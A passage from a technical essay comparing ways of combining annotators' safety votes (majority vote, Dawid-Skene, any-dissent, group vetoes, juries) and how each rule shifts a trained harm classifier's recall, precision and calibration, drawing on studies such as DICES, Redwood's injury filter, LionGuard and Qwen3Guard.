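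Both teams tested their methods on toxic comments, and Zhao and colleagues also tested theirs on pairs of chatbot responses, where the task was to pick the safer one. The last column gives the range across the two versions of each method.

| Test | Majority vote | Assuming independence | Modelling the dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (Balasubramanian and colleagues) | 69% | 72% | 77–79% |
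| Toxic comments (Zhao and colleagues) | 69.1% | 73.5% | 74.9–77.8% |
| Safer of two responses (Zhao and colleagues) | 69.8% | 54.8% | 69.0–73.1% |

The figures for methods that assume annotators err independently come from Dawid-Skene in Zhao and colleagues' tests and from a similar weighted vote in the other study. Dawid-Skene did better than majority vote on toxic comments but barely better than chance at choosing the safer response. Shared errors may explain the weak result, but another older method that also assumes independence scored 73.5% on that task, slightly higher than either version of *CARE*.

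The largest gain Zhao and colleagues report is a 26.8% reduction in error relative to majority vote, on a quality-rating task. Relative to a plain average of the ratings, the reduction was about 9%.

Kohli expects methods like *CARE* to hit the same limit as other ways of weighting votes, but did not test them. The results on toxic comments suggest more room for improvement, at least with the panels used there. Zhao and colleagues used small models of widely varying size as judges, so a better method may have helped more than it would with nine strong models.

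These methods also need a way to distinguish the truth from a shared bias. If every model in a safety panel reacts mainly to offensive words, the strongest common pattern may be the presence of those words, and *CARE* could incorrectly treat it as harm. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-labelled items when that is a risk. The set would help a safety team only if it included the kinds of harm that the panel tends to miss.

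## Disagreement about what counts as harmful

Like Dawid-Skene, methods that model shared errors assume that every output has one true label. If one group of annotators consistently sees a harm that the others don't, these methods have to treat one side as mistaken, using only the votes to determine which.

Suppose five annotators judge 1,000 outputs. All five flag the 50 outputs that contain open abuse. Another 50 contain a coded slur (an innocent-looking phrase that insults a minority), which only the fifth annotator recognises and flags. Nobody flags the remaining 900, which are harmless. The fifth annotator labels every output correctly, while the other four catch only half of the unsafe outputs.

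Dawid-Skene estimates that the four make no errors and counts the fifth annotator's 50 correct flags as false alarms, which lowers that person's estimated specificity to 0.947. A "safe" vote from any of the four then counts as proof that an output is harmless, so every output with the slur gets a posterior probability of zero of being harmful. Majority vote also labels these outputs safe. The any-dissent rule gets all 1,000 labels right.

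If two of the five annotators recognised the slur, Dawid-Skene would switch to labelling all 50 outputs unsafe, while majority vote would still label them safe. Two people who rarely flag anything are unlikely to pick the same 50 outputs by chance, so the most likely explanation under the model is that the other three missed something. But if two annotators misread the policy in the same way, their wrong labels would also override those of the other three.

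### Applying a policy or recording opinions

The fifth annotator is right only under a standard that covers the slur. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes *prescriptive* labelling, in which annotators apply a written policy whatever they think of it, from *descriptive* labelling, in which they give their own views.

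In one study, 60 people in three groups of 20 judged the same 200 tweets for hate speech. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.20 in the group asked whether they personally felt a tweet was hateful and 0.78 in the group given detailed guidelines. The third group received only a short definition of hate speech and reached 0.15, so the definition alone did not improve agreement.

When the policy is detailed, each output has a correct label. Dawid-Skene, majority vote and any-dissent are all reasonable ways to estimate it, and the choice depends on the error rates and consequences of errors discussed earlier. Röttger and colleagues treat disagreement in this setting as a sign that either an annotator or the guidelines need correcting, which is a reason to read disputed outputs before combining the votes.

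Descriptive labels have no true answer, so a Dawid-Skene posterior has no clear meaning for them. Röttger and colleagues argue that reducing such labels to a single verdict defeats the purpose of collecting them. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) contrasts aggregation towards one truth with an approach that treats variation between annotators as information. A builder who needs a yes-or-no label can still apply a k-of-n rule to annotators' opinions, but choosing *k* means deciding how many objections should be enough to label an output harmful.

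### Over 100 raters for each conversation

Most safety datasets have too few votes per output to show how opinion is divided. The *DICES Dataset* includes 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a Google chatbot into unsafe replies. Each of 123 raters in the United States rated every conversation, and the researchers then removed raters whose work looked careless, leaving 104. About 60% of the remaining ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

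With that many flags, the choice of rule matters a great deal. Three randomly chosen raters would produce at least one flag on between 33% and 70% of the conversations, depending on how concentrated the flags were.

In-house safety experts also labelled the conversations, and their labels differed from the raters' majority on 34% of them. The experts chose "unsafe" and the majority "safe" in 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. Requiring fewer flags would remove some disagreements of the first kind but add some of the second. This would improve the labels only if the experts are right, and *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, which compares the two sets of labels, argues against treating the experts' labels as the truth.

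Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, tested whether the disagreement followed demographic lines. Agreement was low in every group, with Krippendorff's alpha ranging from 0.07 among Asian women to 0.24 among Latina women. Age and gender alone made no significant difference, but some combinations of race and gender did. White men's agreement with one another was 26% higher than their agreement with everyone else, and they chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one, compared with about two to one overall. Theirs was the only such ratio that remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. The pool included only nine White men, so a few unusual raters could account for much of the result.

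A larger analysis, *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), covers 252 raters and 1,340 conversations, including these 350. It estimates that Indigenous raters had a 20% chance of flagging a conversation that experts considered benign and a 53% chance of flagging an extreme one. That is a difference of 33 percentage points, compared with only 11 for White raters. The Indigenous raters therefore don't seem to have simply objected more often. Judged by the experts' standard, they were better at telling extreme conversations from benign ones, although there were only ten of them.

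Demographic groups explain only part of the disagreement. *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) compared GPT-4's ratings with those of 112 DICES raters. Raters' agreement with GPT-4 often varied as much within a demographic group as across the whole pool. GPT-4 also couldn't predict which of two racial groups would find a conversation more unsafe. Newer models may do better, but a builder would need to check before using one to stand in for a group's views.

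Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2024), in *There are no solutions, only trade-offs*, found that safety labels from diverse annotators contradict one another and that existing aggregation methods don't remove the contradictions. The methods also erase differences between groups defined by more than one trait, such as race and gender together. Yang and colleagues suggest borrowing measures from social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, to show how much worse minority groups fare.

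### What annotators object to

Asking annotators to explain every vote is expensive, so Oesterling and colleagues inferred each annotator's working policy from the votes. Their method first lists the concepts present in each output, such as a weapon or a change of subject by the chatbot. It then finds a short set of rules that predicts the annotator's flags, and treats an output as safe unless one of the rules applies.

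As a check, one model annotator was told to accept content about weapons and another to accept content about drugs, and the inferred policies reflected the difference. Across five ordinary model annotators and two datasets, the rules reproduced between 71% and 83% of the labels, so they are useful summaries but miss a good deal.

Applying the method to DICES showed that some raters flagged conversations because of what the user had said, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging a harmful remark, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled such replies safe, but their policy didn't clearly settle either case.

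Dawid-Skene would lower the estimated specificity of all these raters if most others voted "safe". That is right for a rater who misread the task, but for one who thinks a chatbot should challenge a racist remark, it settles an open policy question by how much raters agree with each other. Any-dissent has the reverse problem, because it counts votes based on a misreading as well as those based on a serious objection. The builder can use the inferred rules to tell these votes apart.

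### Any-dissent as protection for minorities

Any-dissent rules appeal to people who worry about minorities because the majority can't outvote the one annotator who recognises a slur, but this only helps if that annotator is on the panel. Nine of the 104 DICES raters were Asian women, so a random panel of three raters would include at least one of them only 24% of the time, and would usually label an output safe if only they recognised the harm.

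A larger panel would include more groups, but its raters would also flag more harmless conversations by mistake. Suppose each of 112 raters independently flags a harmless conversation 2% of the time. The chance that none of them flags it is 0.98¹¹², or about 10%, so any-dissent would label about 90% of harmless conversations unsafe. Requiring ten flags would reduce this to fewer than one in 10,000, but a group with nine raters on the panel could then not get a conversation labelled unsafe on its own, even if all nine flagged it.

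The rule also gives careless raters the same veto as people affected by the harm. Some flags have little to do with harm. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) analysed 5,372 comments from people who rated AI-generated images for safety. Raters often cited distortion, poor image quality, or a mismatch between the image and the request. They also tended to rate harm to others above harm to themselves, so an objection may be a guess about how others would feel.

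An "unsafe" label also does not show who objected. Even with the individual votes, a builder cannot tell whether an objection came from an affected group unless the dataset records information about the annotators.

A more serious problem is that flags sometimes harm minorities. Röttger and colleagues cite research showing that non-Black annotators are more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Under an any-dissent rule, one such rating labels an ordinary sentence unsafe, however many Black annotators vote "safe".

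### A veto for each group

A builder could label an output unsafe when most members of any one group flag it, rather than when any single annotator does. If 30 annotators, three from each of ten groups, judge every output, two flags from the same group would be enough to label it unsafe.

| Chance that each annotator flags a harmless output | Labelled unsafe under any-dissent | Labelled unsafe under a group veto |
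|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 96% | 25% |

The group veto does much better because a harmless output is mislabelled only if two people in the same group flag it. This lets a small group's shared objection count without letting one annotator's mistake decide the label. The veto is still risky when annotators often flag harmless outputs, as the 25% in the second row shows, and each additional group adds another chance of a false flag.

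Choosing the groups is difficult. If a category is broad, the people in it who recognise a particular harm can be outvoted by the rest of their group. Narrower categories may have too few annotators to distinguish a shared view from chance. Movva and colleagues found large differences within groups, which makes the choice harder. A group veto also doesn't help speakers of African American English whose harmless text is wrongly labelled unsafe, because it can only add "unsafe" labels.

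Oesterling and colleagues suggest a version that works on rules instead of votes. It takes the rules that describe a group's flags but not the majority's and adds them to the majority's policy. The group's concerns can then apply to outputs that none of its members saw. But if many people in the group misread the task, their mistake becomes a rule too.

Social choice theory offers a veto that doesn't require predefined groups. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, let any set of people block an option if they all reject it and all rank it low enough. A larger set can block more options. In a population of *n* people, a set *S* blocks option *x* if nobody in *S* accepts *x* and

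$$\text{share of options that everyone in }S\text{ prefers to }x>1-\frac{|S|}{n}.$$

A group of 10% of the people can therefore block only options that every member ranks in their bottom 10%. If 112 raters ranked the 350 DICES conversations, one rater could block at most three, and eleven raters with identical rankings could block 34. In the coded-slur example, the fifth annotator makes up 20% of the panel and could block all 50 outputs with the slur. An annotator who rejected every output equally would block none, because none would rank below the others.

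The rule therefore limits the damage a careless annotator can do, and it shows who blocked each option. But it also limits how much a small group can block, even when that group is right about many harms. The rule also needs rankings or graded ratings, while most safety annotators only vote "safe" or "unsafe". With only those votes, a rater who flagged a third of the DICES conversations couldn't block any of them alone, because the votes wouldn't show which ones the rater considered worst.

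### Choosing a jury

Another approach is to decide openly whose judgement the classifier should follow. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment. The person deploying it chooses the jury's make-up, such as six women and six men with a given racial mix. The system samples 100 juries with that make-up, predicts each jury's average rating, and uses the median of those averages.

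The test of the method used 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people. Sixteen moderators of online communities designed juries in which the proportion of non-White members was 2.9 times that in the existing pool of annotators. These juries changed an average of 13.6% of a standard classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that had divided the annotators more than usual. The experiment didn't establish that the new decisions were better.

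Unlike a veto, a jury can correct both false positives and false negatives. If a comment is in African American English, a jury with enough Black members can outvote someone who mistakes the dialect for abuse. The person deploying the system can also match the jury to the topic, for example by adding women when a comment is about women.

The main objection to the method is that this control lets whoever chooses the jurors choose the result. Gordon and colleagues warn that a company could leave out an affected group, or blame the jury for the company's own policy. They also point out that the method needs sensitive personal information about annotators, which might leak.

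The jurors' votes are also predictions. Most annotators had rated only about 20 comments, so the model may have no evidence that a particular person would recognise a coded slur. On a 0-to-4 scale, its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier and 0.81 for a version of the model whose only information about each person was their demographic groups. Group membership alone provided less than a third of the improvement, which is another reason to doubt that a few group labels can represent people's views.

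### Predicting the whole vote

A builder can train a classifier to predict the share of annotators who would flag an output, which avoids having to choose a jury. One operator might then block outputs that at least 10% of people would find unsafe, while another might set the threshold at 50%. The builder doesn't need to discard the minority's votes or ask annotators about their backgrounds.

However, as Gordon and colleagues argue, the share shows how many people disagree but not who they are. Nine flags from 104 raters could be nine unrelated mistakes or come from every Asian woman in the pool. The share also depends on recruitment. If one annotator in five recognises the coded slur, 20% will flag it, but the share falls to 2% if the builder recruits only one such person in 50.

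Keeping a separate share for each group would distinguish these cases, but it requires several ratings from every group on every output. DICES has enough ratings to attempt this for only 350 conversations.

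## How the labelling rule changes a classifier's recall and precision

A classifier scores a new output from its text alone, and the score tends towards the share of similar training examples labelled "unsafe". A wrong label therefore affects the classifier's decisions only if enough similar outputs have the same error to move their scores across the decision threshold. This is why changing a few hundred labels can shift recall a great deal, even though a rule that mislabels more than a thousand outputs can produce nearly the same classifier as a more accurate rule.

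### Mistakes scattered at random

Suppose the annotators' mistakes have nothing to do with the text. In the running example, each of three annotators misses a random 20% of unsafe outputs and flags a random 5% of safe ones. Let *q* be the probability that an output with a particular text is truly unsafe. (The posterior *p* depends on the votes, whereas *q* depends only on the text.) A rule with sensitivity *S* and false-flag rate *F* labels such an output unsafe with probability *qS* + (1 − *q*)*F*. With plenty of training data, the classifier's score settles at that value, which rearranges to

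$$\text{score}=F+(S-F)\,q.$$

*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) analyses what classifiers learn from labels with this kind of error. The table shows the results of applying the formula to the running example.

| Training label | Learned score | A threshold of 0.5 flags outputs with *q* above |
|---|---|---|
| Any-dissent | 0.143 + 0.849*q* | 0.42 |
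| Majority vote, or Dawid-Skene's more probable class | 0.007 + 0.889*q* | 0.55 |
| One annotator's vote | 0.050 + 0.750*q* | 0.60 |
| Dawid-Skene's posterior as a soft label | 0.011 + 0.786*q* | 0.62 |
| Unsafe only if all three flag | 0.0001 + 0.512*q* | 0.98 |

Any-dissent and majority vote give different labels to 1,334 of the 10,000 outputs, but the classifiers trained on those labels make different decisions only for outputs with *q* between 0.42 and 0.55. If the text nearly always shows whether an output is unsafe, and only 20 outputs fall in that range, the classifiers disagree on just those 20. About half of the 20 are unsafe, so any-dissent raises recall by about two percentage points and adds about ten false alarms. The 1,286 extra false flags in the any-dissent labels have almost no effect because they are spread across all kinds of safe output. Only 14% of safe outputs of any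 kind are labelled "unsafe", which is far below the classifier's threshold.

This protection weakens as the panel grows. With five annotators, an any-dissent classifier flags outputs with *q* above 0.35, and with nine it flags those above 0.21. A panel of 14 would label 51% of safe outputs as unsafe, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would flag every output.

Even then, moving the threshold can in theory undo the differences between the five classifiers, because every score in the table rises with *q* and all five therefore rank outputs in the same order. To flag the outputs that are more likely unsafe than safe, the threshold should be (*S* + *F*)/2, which is 0.57 for the any-dissent classifier and 0.45 for the majority classifier.

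A builder who doesn't know *S* and *F* can estimate them from the classifier's scores. Menon and colleagues show that the lowest score approaches *F* and the highest approaches *S*, provided that some texts are clearly safe and others clearly unsafe. Using the share of training labels that are "unsafe" as the threshold requires no estimate of either. That share is 18.5% under any-dissent and 5.2% under majority vote, and with these thresholds both classifiers flag exactly the outputs that are more likely to be unsafe than the average output. This choice minimises the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, but it can produce a great many false alarms when unsafe outputs are rare.

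Menon and colleagues tested the theory by randomly flipping labels in standard datasets, training small neural networks on the result and scoring them on clean labels. On a spam dataset, flipping 10% of the positive labels and 20% of the negative ones raised the average of the two error rates from 6.9% to 7.7%. Flipping 20% and 40% raised it to 10.5%. On handwritten digits, the average stayed at 3.6% with the milder noise and rose to 4.1% with the heavier noise. By comparison, any-dissent in the running example flips 0.8% of the unsafe labels and 14% of the safe ones. Correcting the threshold with estimated error rates worked nearly as well as using the exact rates. With the milder noise, the spam classifier's overall error was 7.51% with estimated rates and 7.48% with exact ones. However, the flips ignored the content of each item, so these experiments meet the theory's main assumption by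 construction.

### How many examples it takes

Random labelling mistakes cancel out only if the training data contain enough similar examples. Suppose the 10,000 outputs fall into 2,000 kinds with five examples each, that 100 kinds are unsafe and 1,900 are safe, and that the classifier learns the most common label within each kind.

Under any-dissent, a safe kind has a 2.3% chance of getting three or more wrong labels out of five. The classifier would therefore wrongly flag about 44 safe kinds along with practically all of the 100 unsafe ones, for a precision of about 69%. With majority-vote labels, it would miss about one unsafe kind and wrongly flag practically no safe ones. With 50 examples of each kind, both classifiers would get nearly everything right. With only one example of each, they could only memorise the labels, so their precision on those outputs would match that of the labels,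 which is 27% for any-dissent and 87% for majority vote.

Even a dataset of a million conversations may contain only a handful about a particular poison, and on that subject the classifier will come close to repeating the rule's labels.

### Flags that gather on borderline outputs

Real annotators don't scatter their flags at random. A history lesson that quotes slurs draws more objections than a recipe does. Let *g* be the output's flag rate, the probability that a randomly drawn annotator flags it. If *n* annotators vote independently, at least one of them flags the output with probability 1 − (1 − *g*)ⁿ, and an any-dissent classifier's score moves towards that number. Setting it equal to 0.5 gives the flag rate at which the classifier starts to raise an alarm:

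$$g^*=1-0.5^{1/n}.$$

If annotators judge an output independently and each is equally likely to flag it as harmful, an any-dissent rule labels it harmful half the time when each annotator's probability of flagging it is 0.21 with three annotators, 0.13 with five and 0.07 with nine. Under majority vote, that probability is 0.5 for any odd number of annotators.

| Share of annotators who would flag the output | Score from any-dissent, three annotators | Score from any-dissent, five annotators | Score from majority vote, three annotators |
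|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| 21% | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| 33% | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| 50% | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.99 | over 0.99 | 0.90 |

If a third of annotators would object to the history lesson, the any-dissent classifier scores it 0.70 and blocks it, while the majority classifier scores it 0.26 and lets it through.

The effect on recall can now be large. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 outputs, 9,200 are plainly harmless, with a flag rate of 2%. Another 400 are blatantly unsafe, with a flag rate of 95%. The last 400 are borderline, with a flag rate of 30%. Of these, 100 are unsafe, but neither the annotators nor the classifier can tell which.

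| Rule (three annotators) | Labels: recall | Labels: precision | Trained classifier: recall | Trained classifier: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-dissent | 93% | 39% | 100% | 63% |
| Majority | 84% | 85% | 80% | 100% |

Training removes the scattered mistakes on harmless outputs, which is why precision improves under both rules. On the borderline outputs, each classifier learns to apply its rule's more common label to every output. Any-dissent labels 66% of them unsafe and its classifier flags them all, while majority vote labels 22% unsafe and its classifier flags none. The gap in recall therefore grows from nine points in the labels to 20 in the classifiers. The any-dissent classifier catches 100 more harmful outputs but raises 300 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if a miss is more than three times as bad as a false alarm.

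### Getting the same recall from a lower threshold

In the flag-rate table, every classifier's score rises with the flag rate, so all three again rank outputs in the same order. A fourth classifier, trained on the individual votes, would learn the flag rate itself. At a threshold of 0.21, it would flag the same outputs as the three-annotator any-dissent classifier does at 0.5. The majority classifier would flag the same outputs at a threshold of 0.11. In general, with *n* annotators, a threshold of *t* on the flag rate matches a threshold of 1 − (1 − *t*)ⁿ on the any-dissent score.

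With ample data and panels of equal size, the any-dissent rule amounts to choosing a low threshold before seeing how it affects the classifier. That threshold also depends on the number of annotators. Expanding a panel from three annotators to five lowers the flag rate that triggers an alarm from 0.21 to 0.13, whether or not the builder wanted a stricter classifier. Keeping the individual votes lets the builder choose the threshold after training.

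Repeating the unsafe examples in the training data has a similar effect. If each appears five times, the odds the classifier assigns to "unsafe" rise fivefold, so an output that would have scored 0.17 scores 0.5.

Training on separate votes also uses more of the information in the annotations. Combining votes usually removes many wrong labels but leaves only one label per item. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *To Aggregate or Not?*, compared upper bounds on the error of classifiers trained each way. They concluded that separate votes are preferable when annotators make many mistakes or when each item has few votes, and their experiments support this.

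The paper doesn't discuss any-dissent, but its formula can be applied to the rule. Any-dissent combines the votes on each output into one label, and in the running example that label is wrong more than twice as often as an individual vote. The limit on error is therefore higher for any-dissent than for separate votes at any size of dataset. This calculation treats a miss and a false flag as equally bad, while someone who chooses any-dissent presumably thinks a miss is worse. But they could instead train on the separate votes and lower the classifier's threshold.

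### Where a lower threshold is not enough

The equivalence fails if some outputs have more votes than others. In the earlier example, a builder sends medical answers to nine annotators and cooking answers to three. A medical answer with a flag rate of 5% gets an any-dissent score of 0.37, while a cooking answer with a flag rate of 10% gets 0.27. The any-dissent classifier ranks the less objectionable answer as more dangerous, and no single threshold can fix that. A classifier trained on the individual votes would rank the two correctly.

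Changing the threshold can also fail because the classifier's scores are unreliable. Menon and colleagues warn that a model too simple for the data can give scores close to 1 however noisy the labels are. A large model that has memorised its training labels gives mostly scores near 0 or 1, so lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 changes few decisions. Choosing the threshold also requires test cases, and ten known unsafe outputs are too few to estimate a classifier's recall well, just as they were too few for an annotator's sensitivity.

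The most serious failure occurs when annotators' mistakes rank harmless outputs above harmful ones. Suppose 20% of annotators recognise a coded slur, and 30% mistake a harmless sentence in African American English for abuse. The harmless sentence has the higher flag rate, so any threshold low enough to flag the slur also flags the harmless sentence. Any-dissent, majority vote and individual votes all produce this ranking.

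*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) gives the general formula for mistakes that depend on the text, which is the formula for random mistakes with *S* and *F* replaced by values that vary from one output to another. The paper proves that the ranking is preserved under certain conditions, one of which is that mistakes are most common on the most doubtful items and become rarer towards both extremes. That condition describes honest mistakes reasonably well. It doesn't fit any-dissent well, because the more harmful a safe output looks, the more likely it is that someone will flag it. The ranking can still be preserved if the flag rate always rises with the true probability of harm, but the slur and the dialect sentence break that condition.

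A second result in the same paper applies even when annotators miss harm and raise false flags equally often on any given text. If they make more mistakes on some texts than on others, a threshold of 0.5 still picks out the outputs that are more likely unsafe than safe, but any other threshold has to change with the text's error rate. To catch everything with at least a 10% chance of being unsafe, the threshold has to be 0.14 where 5% of labels are wrong and 0.34 where 30% are wrong. This affects safety teams that care more about misses than false alarms, because they want a threshold well below 0.5.

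Dawid-Skene is the only rule compared here that can change the order. If the annotators who recognise the slur are generally reliable and those who misread the dialect are generally careless, its weights raise the slur's labels and lower the dialect's. The weights can also have the opposite effect, as they did for the lone annotator whose 50 correct flags were treated as false alarms. Whether Dawid-Skene helps a classifier depends on whether the annotators who recognise the neglected harm agree with the others on everything else.

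### An injury filter with a threshold of 0.002

Published classifiers illustrate these choices, but usually combine several of them. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier built by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to screen a story-writing model. The model adds a sentence to a short passage, and the classifier rejects any sentence in which somebody gets hurt.

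Redwood leaned towards caution at almost every step. The team trained on "unsure" answers as if they were "yes", broke ties in favour of the more injurious answer, and repeated the injurious examples up to five times. But 89% of the training examples had only one label, so the rule for combining votes can't have mattered much.

The results depended heavily on the threshold, which the team set at about 0.002, the lowest value at which readers still liked the filtered stories about as much as unfiltered ones. On 100,033 ordinary test passages, the first version of the classifier missed only two of the 2,447 that contained an injury, but it also rejected 25.5% of the harmless ones (about 24,900), giving a precision of only 9%. Rejecting a sentence does little harm here because the writing model can try again, but a chatbot that refused a quarter of all harmless requests would be useless.

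An any-dissent rule isn't a practical way to reproduce a threshold of 0.002, because if the scores were flag rates, it would take a panel of about 350 annotators. Any-dissent labels also work poorly with thresholds this low. A classifier's lowest score approaches the false-flag rate of its labels, so one trained on the running example's any-dissent labels would give even the most harmless text a score of about 0.14, and a threshold of 0.002 would reject everything. Redwood could use such a low threshold only because its labellers almost never flagged injuries that weren't there.

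Ziegler and colleagues also tried training methods that penalised missed injuries more heavily, and the resulting classifiers behaved very much like the ordinary ones. They didn't measure this rigorously, but I would expect it if such penalties mostly shift the scores, because the team chooses the threshold afterwards.

Adding new training examples had a larger effect. Redwood paid people to write passages that fooled the classifier and then trained it on those passages. Afterwards, people using a tool that suggested word changes needed an average of 26 minutes to find a passage that fooled the classifier, compared with 13 before. Results on ordinary passages hardly changed. Two labellers disagreed on 0.4% of the ordinary test passages but on 10.2% of the ones written to deceive the classifier. If any-dissent labels would have made a difference, it would have been on these deceptive passages,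 but Redwood didn't train a version that could show it.

### Flagging whatever either group's classifier flags

The closest thing to an any-dissent experiment on trained classifiers is a study of hate speech detection. Akhtar, Basile and Patti (2020), in *Modeling Annotator Perspective and Polarized Opinions to Improve Hate Speech Detection*, split the annotators of each dataset into the two groups whose votes differed most. They took a majority vote within each group, trained one classifier on each set of labels, and combined the two into an "inclusive" classifier that flags a tweet if either does. The baseline was a classifier trained on the majority label across all annotators.

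| Dataset | Baseline: recall | Baseline: precision | Inclusive: recall | Inclusive: precision | Extra false alarms per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism | 71% | 81% | 94% | 67% | 1.4 |
| Racism | 19% | 85% | 61% | 53% | 1.2 |
| Homophobia (Italian) | 23% | 42% | 50% | 30% | 3.1 |

Recall rose sharply on all three. The last column, calculated from the averages of five runs, shows fewer false flags per extra catch than in the running example, where each extra catch in the labels added 27. The racism figures are unreliable because the whole dataset has only 100 racist tweets and the test used a fifth of the data.

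It isn't clear that the "either" rule caused the improvement. On sexism, one group's classifier alone reached 91% recall and 72% precision, with about one extra false positive for each extra true positive. Adding the other group's classifier raised recall by three more points, but added nearly four false positives for each extra true positive. Akhtar and colleagues also didn't report how the baseline would have done with a lower threshold. At its ordinary threshold, the baseline caught 19% of the tweets labelled racist. Since under 2% of tweets had that label, the threshold was probably just too high, and lowering it might have closed much of the gap.

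A follow-up, *Whose Opinions Matter?* (Akhtar, Basile and Patti, 2021), used two groups of three people with known backgrounds to label 1,120 tweets about Brexit. One group were migrants, a frequent target of such tweets, and the other was a control group. The published averages imply the following counts for the 168 test tweets, 18 of which counted as hate speech.

| Classifier trained on | Hateful tweets caught (of 18) | False alarms (of 150) |
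|---|---|---|
| Everyone's labels | 11 | 19 |
| Control group's labels | 1 | 3 |
| Migrants' labels | 17 | 25 |
| Inclusive (either group's classifier) | 17 | 26 |

The inclusive classifier, which combined the migrants' classifier with another by an "either" rule, caught no hateful tweets that the migrants' classifier had missed, and it raised one more false alarm. The gain came from asking people who recognise the abuse, though a test with 18 hateful tweets can't settle much. The result also gives some support to worries about majority vote, since pooling the migrants' votes with the control group's made the classifier miss six of the 17 hateful tweets that the migrants' classifier had caught.

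### Leaving disputed examples out

*LionGuard* (Foo and Khoo, 2024) describes a classifier for Singlish, the English creole of Singapore, trained on 138,000 forum posts labelled by three language models. Foo and Khoo considered calling a post unsafe if two of the three models did so, or only if all three did. On 200 posts that they had labelled themselves, unanimity gave more accurate labels, so they chose it. They did not compare the classifiers that each rule would have produced.

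Requiring all three models to agree sounds like a recipe for low recall. If disputed posts had gone into the training data as safe, a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would have flagged only posts with a flag rate above 0.79. But Foo and Khoo left the disputed posts out when they trained the main classifier, which kept 99,597 posts, or 72%. Among the posts that remain, the share labelled unsafe at a given flag rate is

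$$\frac{g^3}{g^3+(1-g)^3},$$

and this passes 0.5 exactly when *g* does. Dropping the disputes therefore puts the cut-off in the same place as majority vote. The cost is that the classifier sees less of the borderline material, where it most needs practice. At a threshold of 0.5, *LionGuard* had a recall of 0.81 and a precision of 0.63, while OpenAI's moderation service managed 0.56 and 0.74 on the same posts.

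All three models labelled 8,375 posts unsafe, about 6% of the total. An any-dissent rule would have added the 38,403 disputed posts and raised the share to 34%, although Foo and Khoo had inspected the collection and found it mostly harmless outside the threads they picked for controversy. They had also tried a fourth model, Llama 2, but dropped it because it labelled nearly every post unsafe. Under an any-dissent rule, keeping it would have given nearly every post an unsafe label.

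### Keeping disputes as a third label

A builder can also keep disputed examples and mark them as such, as the Qwen team did with its "controversial" label. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, doubling the share of safe training examples in early experiments made a classifier more permissive, so it passed borderline items it had previously flagged. The team therefore used different mixes of data to train a strict and a loose model on each half of the dataset, had them label the other half, and treated items as disputed where the two models disagreed. (The report's description of which mix made a model strict contradicts its early experiments, probably by mistake.) Because the disagreements are between two versions of the same kind of model, they show which items lie near the boundary, not which ones people disagree about.

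The team also trained a medium-sized version without the third label. On ToxicChat's user prompts, this two-label classifier had an F1 score of 71.1, compared with 66.2 for the three-label version in strict mode and 80.9 in loose mode. On the Aegis prompts, it scored 86.1, compared with 90.9 in strict mode and 75.3 in loose mode. The third label let the team choose the better mode for each test set. The two-label classifier was tested at only one setting, so the figures don't show whether moving its threshold would have done as well.

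Most of the benefit was on prompts. For the largest model, the F1 scores of strict and loose modes differed by more than 12 points on three of the seven English prompt sets. They differed by less than two points on six of the seven English response sets, and on the seventh, SafeRLHF, strict mode scored 70.5 and loose mode 64.2. The team suggests that datasets disagree more about prompts because some label a doubtful request safe, on the assumption that the model will answer it safely, while others label it harmful. If that is right, a cautious rule changes less when the classifier judges outputs. However, a mode that gains recall and loses precision may have the same F1 score while blocking many more harmless answers.

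## What a classifier's score means under each rule

A calibrated classifier's scores match how often some event happens, and the labelling rule determines the event. Under any-dissent, the score estimates the chance that at least one of *n* annotators objects, and under majority vote, the chance that most of them object. A classifier trained on individual votes estimates the chance that a randomly drawn annotator objects, and one trained on Dawid-Skene posteriors estimates the chance that the output is unsafe according to the fitted model. A developer who reads a score of 0.27 as a 27% chance of harm may therefore be badly wrong, even if the classifier is perfectly calibrated.

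Suppose 10% of annotators would flag a particular output and they vote independently. A perfectly calibrated classifier would give it these scores:

| Training labels | Event that the score predicts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Individual votes | A random annotator flags the output | 0.10 |
| Any-dissent, three annotators | At least one of three flags it | 0.27 |
| Any-dissent, five annotators | At least one of five flags it | 0.41 |
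| Majority of three | At least two of three flag it | 0.03 |
| Dawid-Skene posteriors, three annotators | The output is unsafe according to the model | 0.03 |

The last row gives the average posterior over the votes that three annotators might cast, using the running example's error rates and 5% prevalence. If the model estimated a prevalence of 20% from the rest of the dataset, the same output would score 0.06.

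An operator who blocks everything above 0.20 would block this output with either any-dissent classifier and allow it with the other three. The difference also matters to developers who average scores to estimate how often a new model produces harmful text. A calibrated classifier's average score equals the share of outputs labelled "unsafe". In the running example, 5% of the outputs are actually unsafe, but the share labelled "unsafe" is 18.5% under any-dissent and 5.2% under majority vote.

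### Rare flags and uneven panels

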